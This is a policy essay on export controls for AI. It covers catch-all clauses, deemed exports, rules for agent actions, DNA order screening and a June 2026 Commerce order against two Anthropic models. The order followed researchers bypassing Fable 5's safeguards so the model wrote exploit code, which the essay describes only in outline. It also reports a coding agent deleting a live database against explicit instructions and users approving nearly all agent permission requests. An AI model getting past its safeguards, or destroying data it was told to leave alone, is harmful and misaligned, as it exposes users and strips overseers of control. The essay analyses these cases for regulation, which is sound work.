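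### A catch-all clause for AI

In May 2025 BIS issued a policy statement that comes close to a catch-all for AI. Exporters must consider whether they know that an AI model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*. Reed Smith's *BIS Plans to Rescind Biden-Era AI Diffusion Rule* notes that the statement also covers training on rented computers. BIS may put foreign companies that take part on the Entity List even if they have broken no rule, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*.

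But the statement is about supplying chips and services for training a model. A person who asks a finished model for help with a weapon is outside it. A clause for that case might read:

> 1. A company that provides access to an AI model must stop serving a user once it knows that the user is using or intends to use the model to develop, make or use a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, or to cut off electricity or water to more than 100,000 people.
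> 2. The company must report the facts to the authority within 24 hours and keep its records of the user for one year.
> 3. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability. A court may infer it from conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of them.
> 4. The authority may notify a company in writing that a named user poses an unacceptable risk of such use. The notice lapses after 30 days unless a judge renews it.

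Most of the draft comes from existing law. The list of weapons and the two ways a duty can arise come from the EAR, and the reporting requirement resembles the European duty to notify the authority. DLA Piper (2021) explains that the EU also applies its test to people who provide technical assistance, so a catch-all can cover services as well as goods. The draft doesn't provide for a licence because no authority would license help with a nerve agent. The time limit in the fourth paragraph is new.

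Covering attacks on power and water goes beyond the old list of weapons, and drafters would soon hear proposals to add other end uses. Article 5, a separate clause, is a European precedent for such additions. It covers unlisted surveillance tools that may be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. But SIPRI finds no agreed list of military and security uses of AI that deserve special restriction, and each new end use would give companies more borderline cases to judge.

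### Testing the clause

The clinic break-in would not trigger the clause because, though serious, it was not one of the named catastrophes. A legislature could add computer break-ins to the list, but the clause would still apply only if the app firm knew about this one. Suppose that one in 10,000 people who ask a coding assistant about exposed services is planning a break-in. A warning sign 100 times as common among intruders as among honest users would raise the probability that a user is planning one from 0.01 percent to about 1 percent. Reaching 50 percent would take two independent signs of that strength, and the man who broke into the clinic gave no sign that clear.

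A catch-all therefore works best against someone who reveals a rare and terrible purpose. For example, an anonymous user with a throwaway email address might ask how to spread a pathogen through a ventilation system and say that he wants to kill the people inside. The company would know enough to stop helping him, because its duty depends on what he is doing, not who he is. But its report may contain little more than an internet address and the conversation, and he could open an account with another company an hour later. The authority could use the fourth paragraph to warn other companies, but only if it can describe him in a way they can recognise.

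Export control's warning signs would be of little help in identifying a dangerous chatbot user. The first on BIS's list is a customer who is reluctant to say what a product is for. That is a useful sign in a buyer of industrial lasers, but hardly anybody tells a chatbot company why they want an answer. Another sign is little or no business background, which describes most subscribers. Regulators would need a new list based on the content and pattern of requests, and they would have to decide how much of it to publish, since attackers could read it too.

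A provider that chooses not to look is harder to deal with. BIS's warning against self-blinding covers information that reaches a company in the normal course of business. A firm that switched off its misuse filters the week after the clause took effect would look guilty, but one that had never kept its customers' conversations, and advertised this as privacy, would not have cut off any information it normally received. Drafters would also have to settle whether a company counts as knowing what its software has flagged but no employee has read. If it does, the company may send the authority thousands of false alarms, and if it doesn't, the company has a reason to leave the flags unread.

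American law on child sexual abuse material shows how much this can matter. It requires online companies to report such material when they know of it, but not to search for it. In 2023 Apple made 267 reports and Facebook about 17.8 million, according to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which receives them. The two companies' services differ, but a gap that large mostly reflects how hard each one looked.

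A legislature could require a minimum of monitoring, but then the clause would become an ordinary deployment rule that imposes costs on every provider. BIS's treatment of banks suggests a compromise. Banks can't investigate every payment, but Davis Polk explains that BIS can treat them as knowing of a violation if they finance a deal despite warning signs. BIS recommends that they check customers, and sometimes customers' customers, against lists of firms that have shipped sensitive goods to Russia. An AI provider could similarly run a few automatic checks for the purposes named in the clause and have people read only the worst results. No version of the clause would help with a model whose weights are public.

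Such a clause is useful because it doesn't depend on training compute, parameter counts or any other measure that may be out of date in a year. If a small model turns out to be dangerous in a way nobody predicted, its provider already has a duty to act on what it knows. The clause works better as an addition to a list of models or uses than as a replacement, because it has no effect until someone learns of the danger.

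Vagueness is a smaller problem for the draft than for the clauses on chips, because nobody runs a legitimate business making nerve agents, while many Chinese companies sell to both civilian and military customers. Even firms with experienced export lawyers struggle with the chip clauses. Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear, Industry Officials Say* (2025) reported that the chip industry's trade association asked BIS to explain several of its 2025 warning signs. A month earlier, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Chip Guidance Signals Aggressive Enforcement on the Way, Law Firms Say* (2025) reported that BIS planned larger penalties where exporters ignored such signs.

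The chilling of lawful use worries me-too compliance departments less than it should worry legislators.

Such departments tend to copy the most cautious company in their industry, because refusing a customer costs them so little. An exporter that drops a doubtful sale may lose millions of dollars, so it has a reason to investigate. An AI company that closes a virology student's account loses perhaps $20 a month and avoids any risk of a penalty. A safe harbour for companies that investigate honestly would help, if it were simpler than the one BIS proposed in 2004. A quick appeal for the student would also help.

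The power to send notices carries the greatest danger of abuse. Officials can use a vague phrase such as "unacceptable risk" to pressure a company they dislike or to gain something in a trade negotiation, and a private letter makes that hard to detect. The draft limits a notice to one named user, so the authority could not use it to withdraw a whole model. Under the draft's 30-day limit, the letters on chip-design software would have lapsed before BIS gave them up in trade negotiations, unless a judge had seen evidence of the military risk and renewed them.

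## Deemed exports and rules on single answers or actions

The deemed-export rule is the closest thing in export law to a rule on a single answer. It applies to something as small as the Texas engineer's explanation to a foreign colleague across a desk, even if neither of them means any harm. A catch-all clause, by contrast, depends on what a company knows about its customer.

### What counts as a release

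The EAR call such a disclosure a release. According to BIS, a release happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals controlled technology or source code, or when someone passes on such material in speech or writing. The requirement that an inspection reveal something dates from 2016. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) included visual inspection of American equipment and facilities by foreign nationals, so a factory tour could in principle be a release even if the visitors learned nothing.

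An employee who gives a foreign colleague a password, knowing that it will open controlled files, needs the same permission as for handing over the files. But sending files abroad under strong end-to-end encryption usually does not count as an export, as long as the company does not deliberately store them in a country under a US arms embargo. Because the deemed export rule does not cover object code, a foreign employee can run a controlled program at work without the licence she might need to read its source code.

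Most American university research avoids the rule through an exclusion for fundamental research, which covers research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and on which they have accepted no restrictions. The exclusion still applies if a sponsor checks a draft for its own trade secrets or briefly delays publication to protect a patent, but not if the researchers let the sponsor decide what they may publish. Teaching a course from a university's catalogue is also exempt, so a professor can explain something freely in a lecture but might need a licence to explain it to the same student in a company laboratory.

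### What auditors found

The exclusion applies to the results of research. Sharing knowledge needed to do the research may still require a licence, and this has caused years of argument about laboratory equipment. The EAR define the "use" of an item as operating, installing, maintaining, repairing, overhauling and refurbishing it. Some senior BIS officials took the "and" to mean that all six were required, so on their reading a professor who only explained how to operate a machine had not released "use" technology. In *Deemed Export Controls May Not Stop the Transfer of Sensitive Technology* (2004), the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General objected that hardly anyone does all six. Its inspectors found a controlled machine tool at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government research agency, in a laboratory that had about 45 foreign guest researchers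 at any time. NIST officials had not known that instructions for using such a machine could need a licence.

In 2005 BIS asked for comments on changing "and" to "or" in the definition. Many of the 311 comments warned that the new wording would cover routine work by foreign students and employees, and BIS dropped the idea the next year. *The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization* (2007), by the Deemed Export Advisory Committee, which the Commerce Secretary had set up to review the rule, pointed out that under the old wording two people could learn three functions each and pool what they knew. The committee still preferred the old wording if the rest of the system stayed as it was. Officials remained unsure what the definition meant. GAO's *Export Controls* (2011) reports that the National Institutes of Health applied for 37 licences on the Commerce Department's advice. The department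 spent 17 months processing the applications before saying that the institutes no longer needed to apply.

Few employers applied. The department received between 706 and 1,056 applications a year from 2002 to 2007, and it refused a total of 24 over five of those years. Three companies submitted 54 percent of the recent applications. The committee thought that many universities and firms either did not know about the rule or had found ways to work outside it.

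GAO tried to estimate the gaps in deemed-export licensing. From 2004 to 2009, the United States approved about 1.05 million skilled-worker visas in technical fields for people from 13 countries of concern. Deemed-export licences covered 3,178 people from those countries over the same period, equal to about 0.3 percent of the number of visas. Most of the others may have needed no licence, because they never saw controlled technology or because their employers' technology could be freely exported to their home countries. But the Commerce Department was poorly placed to find those who did need one, because it screened only 150 visa applications for possible deemed exports in 2009, down from 54,000 in 2001.

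The department also did not check what happened after it granted a licence. Almost every licence carried conditions, such as limits on which computers the employee could use. The department began a programme to monitor them in 2006 and ended it after the 2007 fiscal year, citing its budget and other priorities. Over six years it fined 14 companies a total of about $2.3 million for unlicensed releases, an average of roughly $164,000 each.

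A licence also covers more than one conversation. Physics Today's *Deemed export controls expected to be eased* explains that an employer needs one for each controlled technology that a person uses. Once the employer has the licence, the engineer in Texas can keep answering her colleague's questions about that technology. A single act triggers the licence requirement, but BIS decides whether a particular person may have access to a particular technology. An office handling about a thousand applications a year probably couldn't run such a rule any other way.

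The advisory committee wanted to replace the system with strict controls on a few militarily important technologies and faster treatment for "trusted entities" that trained their staff, reported who had received controlled information and accepted annual audits. Officials would also have considered where a person was born and had lived to judge their probable loyalty. Twelve business groups questioned whether the plan was practical, according to the National Foreign Trade Council's *NFTC and CEE Critical of Advisory Committee Report on Deemed Exports* (2008). BIS still relies on a person's latest citizenship or residency.

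The complaints have not changed much either. In 2020 GAO found that government guidance did not address the issues most relevant to universities. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) reports that 35 percent of companies complained of delays in deemed-export licences.

The deemed export rule is the government's only rule on single disclosures, but BIS left deemed exports out of the new licence requirements when it restricted advanced chips in October 2022. American companies therefore don't need a licence to show the controlled chip technology to Chinese employees in the United States, even though it is some of the technology the government most wanted to keep from China. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024), the government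 reasoned that access to foreign talent was worth more to national security than the licences would have been. BIS relies partly on the companies to control who sees what, but the inspector general found that BIS had no programme to assess how well they do this.

### The Roth case

The committee reported in 2007 that prosecutors had taken only one deemed-export case to trial. The best-known prosecution for this kind of disclosure was of J. Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee who worked on an Air Force project to steer drones with plasma devices. He shared technical data from the project with two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, and took project documents on a trip to China. Because the work was military, prosecutors charged him under the Arms Export Control Act instead of the EAR. In 2008 a jury convicted him of conspiracy, wire fraud and 15 counts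 of violating the Act, and a judge later sentenced him to four years in prison. An appeals court upheld the convictions in 2011. It held that prosecutors had to prove Roth knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the data was on the government's list of controlled arms.

Prosecutors could charge separate disclosures because they could identify the students involved and had written reports and a contract that restricted the data. The university's export-control officer had also warned Roth, which helped prove what he knew. A spoken conversation leaves very little evidence without such records.

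### When a model's answer is an export

An AI model can now do some of what Roth did. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that a model's answer can itself be controlled. Both the EAR and the State Department's arms-export rules define controlled information by what it helps someone make or use, and neither definition depends on whether a person wrote it. If the user is abroad, the answer leaves the country like any other export. If the user is a foreign visitor in Boston, the same answer is a deemed export. (Whether using a hosted model also releases the model itself is a separate question, which arose in the June 2026 order against Anthropic.)

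The Law Reform Institute, a research group, tested models from four leading American developers with the help of an expert in the arms-export rules. It asked plain questions, without trying to get round the models' safeguards. Every model produced information in at least one category that the expert thought the rules would probably cover. The testers did not build anything to find out whether the answers were correct. Correctness matters legally because both definitions cover information that is necessary for making or using an item, and a guidance design that does not work is not necessary for either. But a developer could hardly rely on this as a defence, since it would have to know which answers were wrong.

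Published information is exempt, so a developer can argue that its model's answers are too because it learned from public material. Just Security thinks this will often be true but gives three reasons why it may fail. The most important is that a model can combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published. A working design may be controlled even if the list of parts, textbook equation and forum post behind it are each free to export. Some of the training material may also not meet the legal tests for publication, which are stricter for arms than for civilian technology. Finally, an answer to one user is not itself a publication, even if anybody can open an account.

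Under the EAR, the exporter is the person in the United States with the authority to decide on and control the sending of an item. The foreign user is the recipient, so Just Security concludes that the developer is the exporter when it runs its own closed model and gives the user access. Civil liability under export law is strict, so a developer could be liable even if the user tricked the model. Just Security's conclusion is harder to apply to the coding assistant, where control of the sending is split between the developer, which runs the model, and the app firm, which decides who may use it.

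Export officers normally deal with a fixed document and a named recipient. An expert can take hours to decide whether a document contains controlled technology, and the decision also depends on who will read it. In an example from Just Security, a Canadian in Canada may receive an answer without a licence, while a South African in the United States might need one and a Russian in Russia might not be allowed the answer at all. The two sets of rules also differ in how they treat people with several nationalities. To comply fully, a chatbot would need to check its users' passports and give different users different answers to the same question.

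Applying for a licence for each answer would be unworkable. BIS reports about 30,500 licence applications of all kinds in 2025, with an average wait of 62 days, in its *Annual Report to Congress*. In mid-2025, ChatGPT was receiving about that many prompts every second. A developer could refuse all questions about aerospace, advanced manufacturing and the other controlled fields, but it would lose many honest engineers to foreign models. Just Security recommends that the government set strict expectations for the most sensitive subjects, allow more flexibility elsewhere and take account of what people can already learn from foreign models. The advisory committee gave much the same advice about human experts in 2007.

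The existing rule works much better for an AI company's own staff. Foreign employees may use unreleased models that have fewer safeguards than the public versions, and some of the answers could be deemed exports. But the company already knows its employees' citizenship. It can train them, restrict their access to the models and log their use, as universities and defence firms do under technology control plans. The law is the same in both cases, and compliance is easier only because the company knows who is reading the answers.

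### What counts as one action

An AI agent makes the unit of regulation even less clear. Suppose a company asks an agent to cut its software bills. Overnight, the agent reads 400 invoices, logs in to 30 accounts, writes to six suppliers and cancels two subscriptions, one of which the payroll department needed. This could count as one action, because the company gave one instruction, or as several hundred, because the agent used a tool for each step.

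A rule that applied to every tool call would treat opening an invoice the same as cancelling payroll. If the whole job counted as one action, a manager would have to approve it before anyone knew what the agent would do. A sensible rule would fall between these and require a check at steps that spend money, delete something or commit the company to obligations to others. Drafters would need to add some steps that change nothing, such as opening medical records, because reading them can itself cause harm. A harmful job made up entirely of minor steps would still go unchecked.

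It may also be unclear who acted. The company gave the instruction, the app firm chose the agent's tools, and the developer trained the model. The agent may also have passed part of the job to another firm's agent. A Canadian tribunal and the California legislature have both rejected attempts to blame the software. In 2024 the tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice from its website's chatbot, despite the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They may still dispute causation and one another's share of the fault, so the law does not settle how the three companies should divide the cost of the missed payroll.

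Export law's test for who counts as an exporter may help here. If whoever has the authority to determine and control a step is responsible for it, then the company that can set the agent's spending limit is responsible for an excessive payment. The app firm would be responsible if it offered no way to set a limit.

### Official rules for agents

Governments have begun to write guidance at this level, though little of it is binding. Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit the tools and data an agent can reach and to give each agent an identity traceable to a person or organisation. It also recommends human approval at significant points, such as before an agent makes a payment or permanently deletes data. In the United States, NIST published a concept paper in February 2026 on how to identify agents, authorise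 what they do and link their actions to the people they act for.

In finance, FINRA, the private body that oversees American brokers under federal supervision, warned in its December 2025 annual oversight report that AI agents might act without human approval. It suggested that firms consider how to track agents' actions and where to involve a person. The report created no new duties, but a binding rule already covers single orders. Since 2011 the Securities and Exchange Commission has required brokers with direct access to an exchange to run automatic checks on each order, including its price and size, before sending it. In 2012 faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and the firm lost over $460 million. The commission fined it $12 million for inadequate controls. Software can check orders this fast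 because each one has fields for price and quantity, which an email to a supplier lacks.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and most companies that use them must keep the logs for at least six months. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or another physical feature, the Act also normally requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for the police and border authorities. This rule controls what people do with a system's answer, and applying it to every step an agent takes would be very expensive.

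Human approval is also less useful when people pay little attention to what they approve. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approved 93 percent of the agent's requests for permission. Nearly all the requests may have been harmless, or people may have stopped reading them. In either case, their approvals would satisfy a law that required only human approval.

### Screening DNA orders

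Companies that make DNA to order already check single transactions for danger. A customer uploads a genetic sequence, and software compares it with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If part of it matches a dangerous organism better than any harmless one, an expert reviews the order. The company may then ask who the customer is and what the DNA is for, and it can refuse the order or contact the authorities. Many large suppliers have screened orders voluntarily for years. A 2024 American framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025 an executive order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, but they missed the deadline. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening a legal duty.

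The content check is good but imperfect. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that some screening software missed many of them. After updates, the software caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. The team did not make the toxins, so nobody knows how many would have been dangerous.

Screening is easier for DNA suppliers than for a company that sells answers, because they can compare an order with a limited list of known dangers and have days to do it before they post a physical product to an address. When they find a suspicious match, they also ask about the customer, since a vaccine laboratory and a poisoner may order the same gene. A screening rule thus starts with a single action and becomes an end-user control in difficult cases.

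### Harm and context

Action rules can stop accidents, which most export controls were not meant to do. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database after he told it to make no changes. A lock that required his approval for each deletion could have saved the data, regardless of which model the agent ran on or how much computing power was used to train it.

The same narrow focus on a single answer is a weakness when the harm depends on the user's purpose. A filter that refused the clinic intruder's questions would also refuse them from the clinic's own technician. To tell the two apart, the app firm would have to keep track of earlier questions and know something about who was asking. A rule that required this would regulate the whole service.

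Checks on actions may therefore work better where the action takes effect than where a model suggests it. A DNA supplier can screen an order without knowing whether a student or an AI agent placed it, and a bank can hold a large payment in the same way. Neither needs the AI developer's cooperation, so these checks also work against models with published weights. The clinic's equivalent checkpoint is the login to its own computers, but a small clinic has far less to spend on security than a bank.

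## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict access to an AI model for the first time. The Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use the model, even though its weights never left the developer's control. Within hours, the model was unavailable to everyone.

### From release to return

On 9 June the AI developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Mythos 5 was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the public and had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company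 set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence for any export, re-export or transfer of either model, including release to foreign persons inside the United States, even Anthropic's own employees. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. The requirement would last until BIS changed or withdrew it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic reportedly had about 90 minutes to comply. It could not reliably check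 users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone that evening.

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that the letter allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees and to its own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained under the original restrictions.

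On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, while Mythos 5 returned only to approved American organisations.

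Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, had sued on 23 June to overturn the order. It dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. No court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

### Two accounts of the weakness

The order followed a report from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the model then identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive passed the findings to the Treasury secretary. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, would not confirm this to a House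 committee in July. He said the order rested on the government's own evaluation and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026).

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the government's side in public. He said the weakness could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). An unnamed White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after officials had begged the company for hours to cooperate.

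Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It later reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

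Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that this result was of little use to an attacker. It is weaker evidence about the safeguards, because a person who gets past a filter once might adapt the method for something worse. Anthropic said nobody had found a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, but expected that people would eventually find some. The government disclosed no specific threat, so outsiders had only Anthropic's tests to examine.

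Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. The Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department shut down a product even though its own experts rated the original safeguards highly, but they may have reached that view only after the order.

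### What the order attached to

The letter combined three types of rule. It named two models (a model rule), relied on a clause about foreign military intelligence (an end-user rule) and controlled who could have access (a deployment rule).

The order was unusually narrow for a rule attached to models. It did not describe Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by training compute, test scores or any other property, so a rival with an equally capable model could not tell whether the same restriction might apply to it. The order also treated two very different deployments alike. The reported weakness was in Fable 5's safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards because Anthropic relied on choosing its users carefully. Yet the government allowed Mythos 5 back first, which it could do because officials knew which organisations would use it. That decision is hard to explain if the danger lay in the model alone.

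Under the military-intelligence clause, section 744.22 of the EAR, BIS may require a licence for "specific exports" if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in China, Russia or certain other countries (BIS, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*). The clause would cover a Russian military intelligence officer with a Fable 5 account, but not a Canadian paralegal at Legion. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds some factual basis for the risk in the models' reported offensive abilities, but no precedent for using the clause against every foreign person regardless of country or end use.

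Commerce could reply that Anthropic could not tell the officer from the paralegal, so any foreign account might lead to diversion. This is a reasonable worry about a service that anyone can join with an email address. But the officer could also claim to be American, and the same reasoning would cover almost any online software that a spy might find useful. The clause also carries a presumption of denial, so the paralegal's employer would probably have been refused a licence if it had applied.

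### Whether access is an export

The legal dispute begins with what Commerce was controlling. Rozenshtein thinks model weights fit the EAR most clearly because they are the technology itself. A foreign engineer who handles the weights at Anthropic's office might therefore receive a deemed export. But Fable 5's customers never received the weights. Mayer Brown adds that the letter controlled the models themselves, which even the AI Diffusion Rule had not done. The firm also notes that the letter did not identify the items that the models would be needed to develop, make or use.

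Commerce therefore had to treat access as an export. For foreigners inside the United States, it needed to show that using a model releases controlled technology. Hughes Hubbard's *Commerce and State Departments Revise Technology Export Definitions* explains that theoretical or potential access alone is not necessarily enough under the definition of "release" in BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat this as a release of the model. "Not necessarily" leaves Commerce a little room to argue that access is enough, but it would still have to explain what controlled technology the answer reveals.

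For users abroad, Commerce needed to show that Anthropic had sent the model out of the country. BIS's own advice suggested that remote use did not count as an export, and Mayer Brown notes that the agency's opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 were still on its website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The vote suggests many members thought BIS lacked that power, although a new bill is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018.

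Commerce's best reply may be that someone who asks a model enough questions can copy some of its abilities without seeing its weights, by training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of this practice, called distillation. Harvard Law Review compares it to reconstructing source code from object code, which is laborious but sometimes possible. The deemed-export rule nevertheless leaves object code out, so the Review argues that the possibility of distillation should not count as a release either.

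The comparison works only for users inside the United States, because a company that sends controlled object code abroad may still need a licence. Distillation also takes a very large number of answers, so it would justify a limit on bulk questioning much better than a ban on a foreign user's first question.

Commerce might have argued that each answer is itself controlled technology. This would avoid the problem of release, since the user receives the answer. But the letter did not mention answers or identify any controlled item that they would help someone make. Harvard Law Review also points out that an answer the model has not yet written gives at most potential access, which brings the argument back to the 2016 rule.

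The letter's other legal ground was the power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The statute expressly lets the Commerce secretary do this by informing a person that a licence is required (LegalFix), but the version on FindLaw limits the power to technology that the government has identified through a process with a notice and comment period. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process and, if not, on what basis he could skip it.

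Kessler told the House committee that the order had gone through no interagency review and that the law required none. He said BIS normally consults the State, Defense and Energy departments on licence applications but does not necessarily do so for is-informed letters. His explanation fits the military-intelligence clause better than the interim power, which comes from a statute with its own procedure. Congress tied the interim power to technology already identified, which weakens the argument Commerce could make that such a power is useless if officials must first wait for public comments.

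Legion's lawsuit might have settled some of these questions. The company argued that no statute could support the order and invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency makes a decision of great economic or political importance. It also cited an exemption for "informational materials" in the law on economic sanctions, a less direct argument because Lutnick had not relied on that law.

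### Why everyone lost access

The reported concern was a single method of bypassing one product's safeguards, and the legal concern was a few foreign intelligence services. The letter extended the restriction to all foreign persons, and Anthropic then had to extend it to all users.

To comply more narrowly, Anthropic would have needed to know the citizenship of the person behind every request, which foreign citizens were US permanent residents, and where each business customer was incorporated. As the R Street Institute notes, sign-up forms for such services do not ask for nationality, and users can hide their location with cheap software. Even perfect location data would not have been enough, because the order also covered a foreign engineer in San Francisco. If the customer was an app firm, such as the seller of the coding assistant in the running example, Anthropic would have needed the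 same facts about the firm's users, with whom it had no direct relationship.

Other restrictions would have required different information.

| Restriction | What the provider must know | Could it find out quickly? |
|---|---|---|
| No foreign persons | Citizenship and residency status of every user | No |
| No users in certain countries | Each user's location | Roughly, but users can disguise it |
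| No foreign military intelligence | Each user's real employer | Rarely, since such users would hide it |
| Only approved organisations | Which organisation holds the account | Yes, if the list is short |
| No requests of a certain kind | The content of each request | Yes, with some errors |

Lutnick's second letter used the approach in the fourth row. It approved organisations together with their foreign employees, so Anthropic did not have to check anyone's nationality. Anthropic fixed the reported weakness with a filter on requests, the approach in the last row. Nationality checks could not have fixed it, because an American could use the same method, and the order did not stop Americans from passing the answers on. If the man who broke into the clinic was American, the order did not cover him either. The shutdown would have stopped him from using Fable 5, but he could have switched to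 another model.

Rozenshtein also warned that the ban on foreign staff might keep Anthropic's researchers away from the model they needed to repair. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, write that as many as 70 percent of technical staff at leading laboratories are foreign-born. That figure includes citizens and permanent residents, who could still work on the models, so the order affected a smaller share of staff.

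### Speed, secrecy and selection

The order is easiest to defend if the government was right about the weakness. According to Rasser, the letter came at the end of a 24-hour scramble. A public rule would have taken longer and alerted attackers that there was a weakness to find. The possible harm was also serious. Anthropic itself had warned in April, when it first shared a Mythos model with selected organisations, that the model's ability to find vulnerabilities made wider distribution too risky (Fortune, 2026). The dispute ended in 18 days with a new safeguard and a promise to report malicious activity.

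The same speed meant that the government switched off a product before anyone outside had tested its claim. Cyber-defenders lost Mythos 5 for two weeks, and Legion told the court that losing Fable 5 was threatening its business. Anthropic also promised early government access to future models, dedicated research teams and a large amount of computing power for government testing and research. These commitments may be useful, but they go well beyond fixing the reported weakness. A company whose main new product is off the market is under pressure to make such promises, whether or not officials ask for them.

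Critics object most to the lack of a published standard. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) argues that developers cannot plan around criteria they have not seen. The letter that ended the controls set no criteria for reimposing them, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026). In August, five senators were still asking how officials would distinguish an isolated bypass from a capability that poses an unacceptable risk.

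The government also acted against only Anthropic, with which it was already in conflict. In March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on military use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. This does not prove retaliation, since officials may have received a report about only one product. They could have addressed the suspicion of retaliation by publishing a test and running it on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Anthropic said could produce the same results.

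The Atlantic Council would require officials to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before issuing an emergency order and to notify congressional committees within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless officials produced new evidence. The expiry date would have made no difference here, because the order lasted only 18 days. The written finding would have mattered more, because Anthropic and Congress could have disputed it. Rasser proposes a 72-hour emergency review and remedies that could range from only a patch and monitoring for a narrow bypass to a shutdown for an acute threat. Officials and Anthropic would still have disagreed about which kind of case Fable 5 was, but an independent agency would have had to decide.

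The order also gave foreign developers a sales argument. The Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model the next day and promoted it as something any business could download and run without worrying about borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser call the release a response to the order. Z.ai could hardly have built the model in a day, so the order probably affected its marketing more than the model itself. Some European lawmakers also saw a risk in depending on American models and called Washington's power over them a "kill switch".

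### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices asked, but did not order, OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On 26 June OpenAI gave the model to about 20 companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

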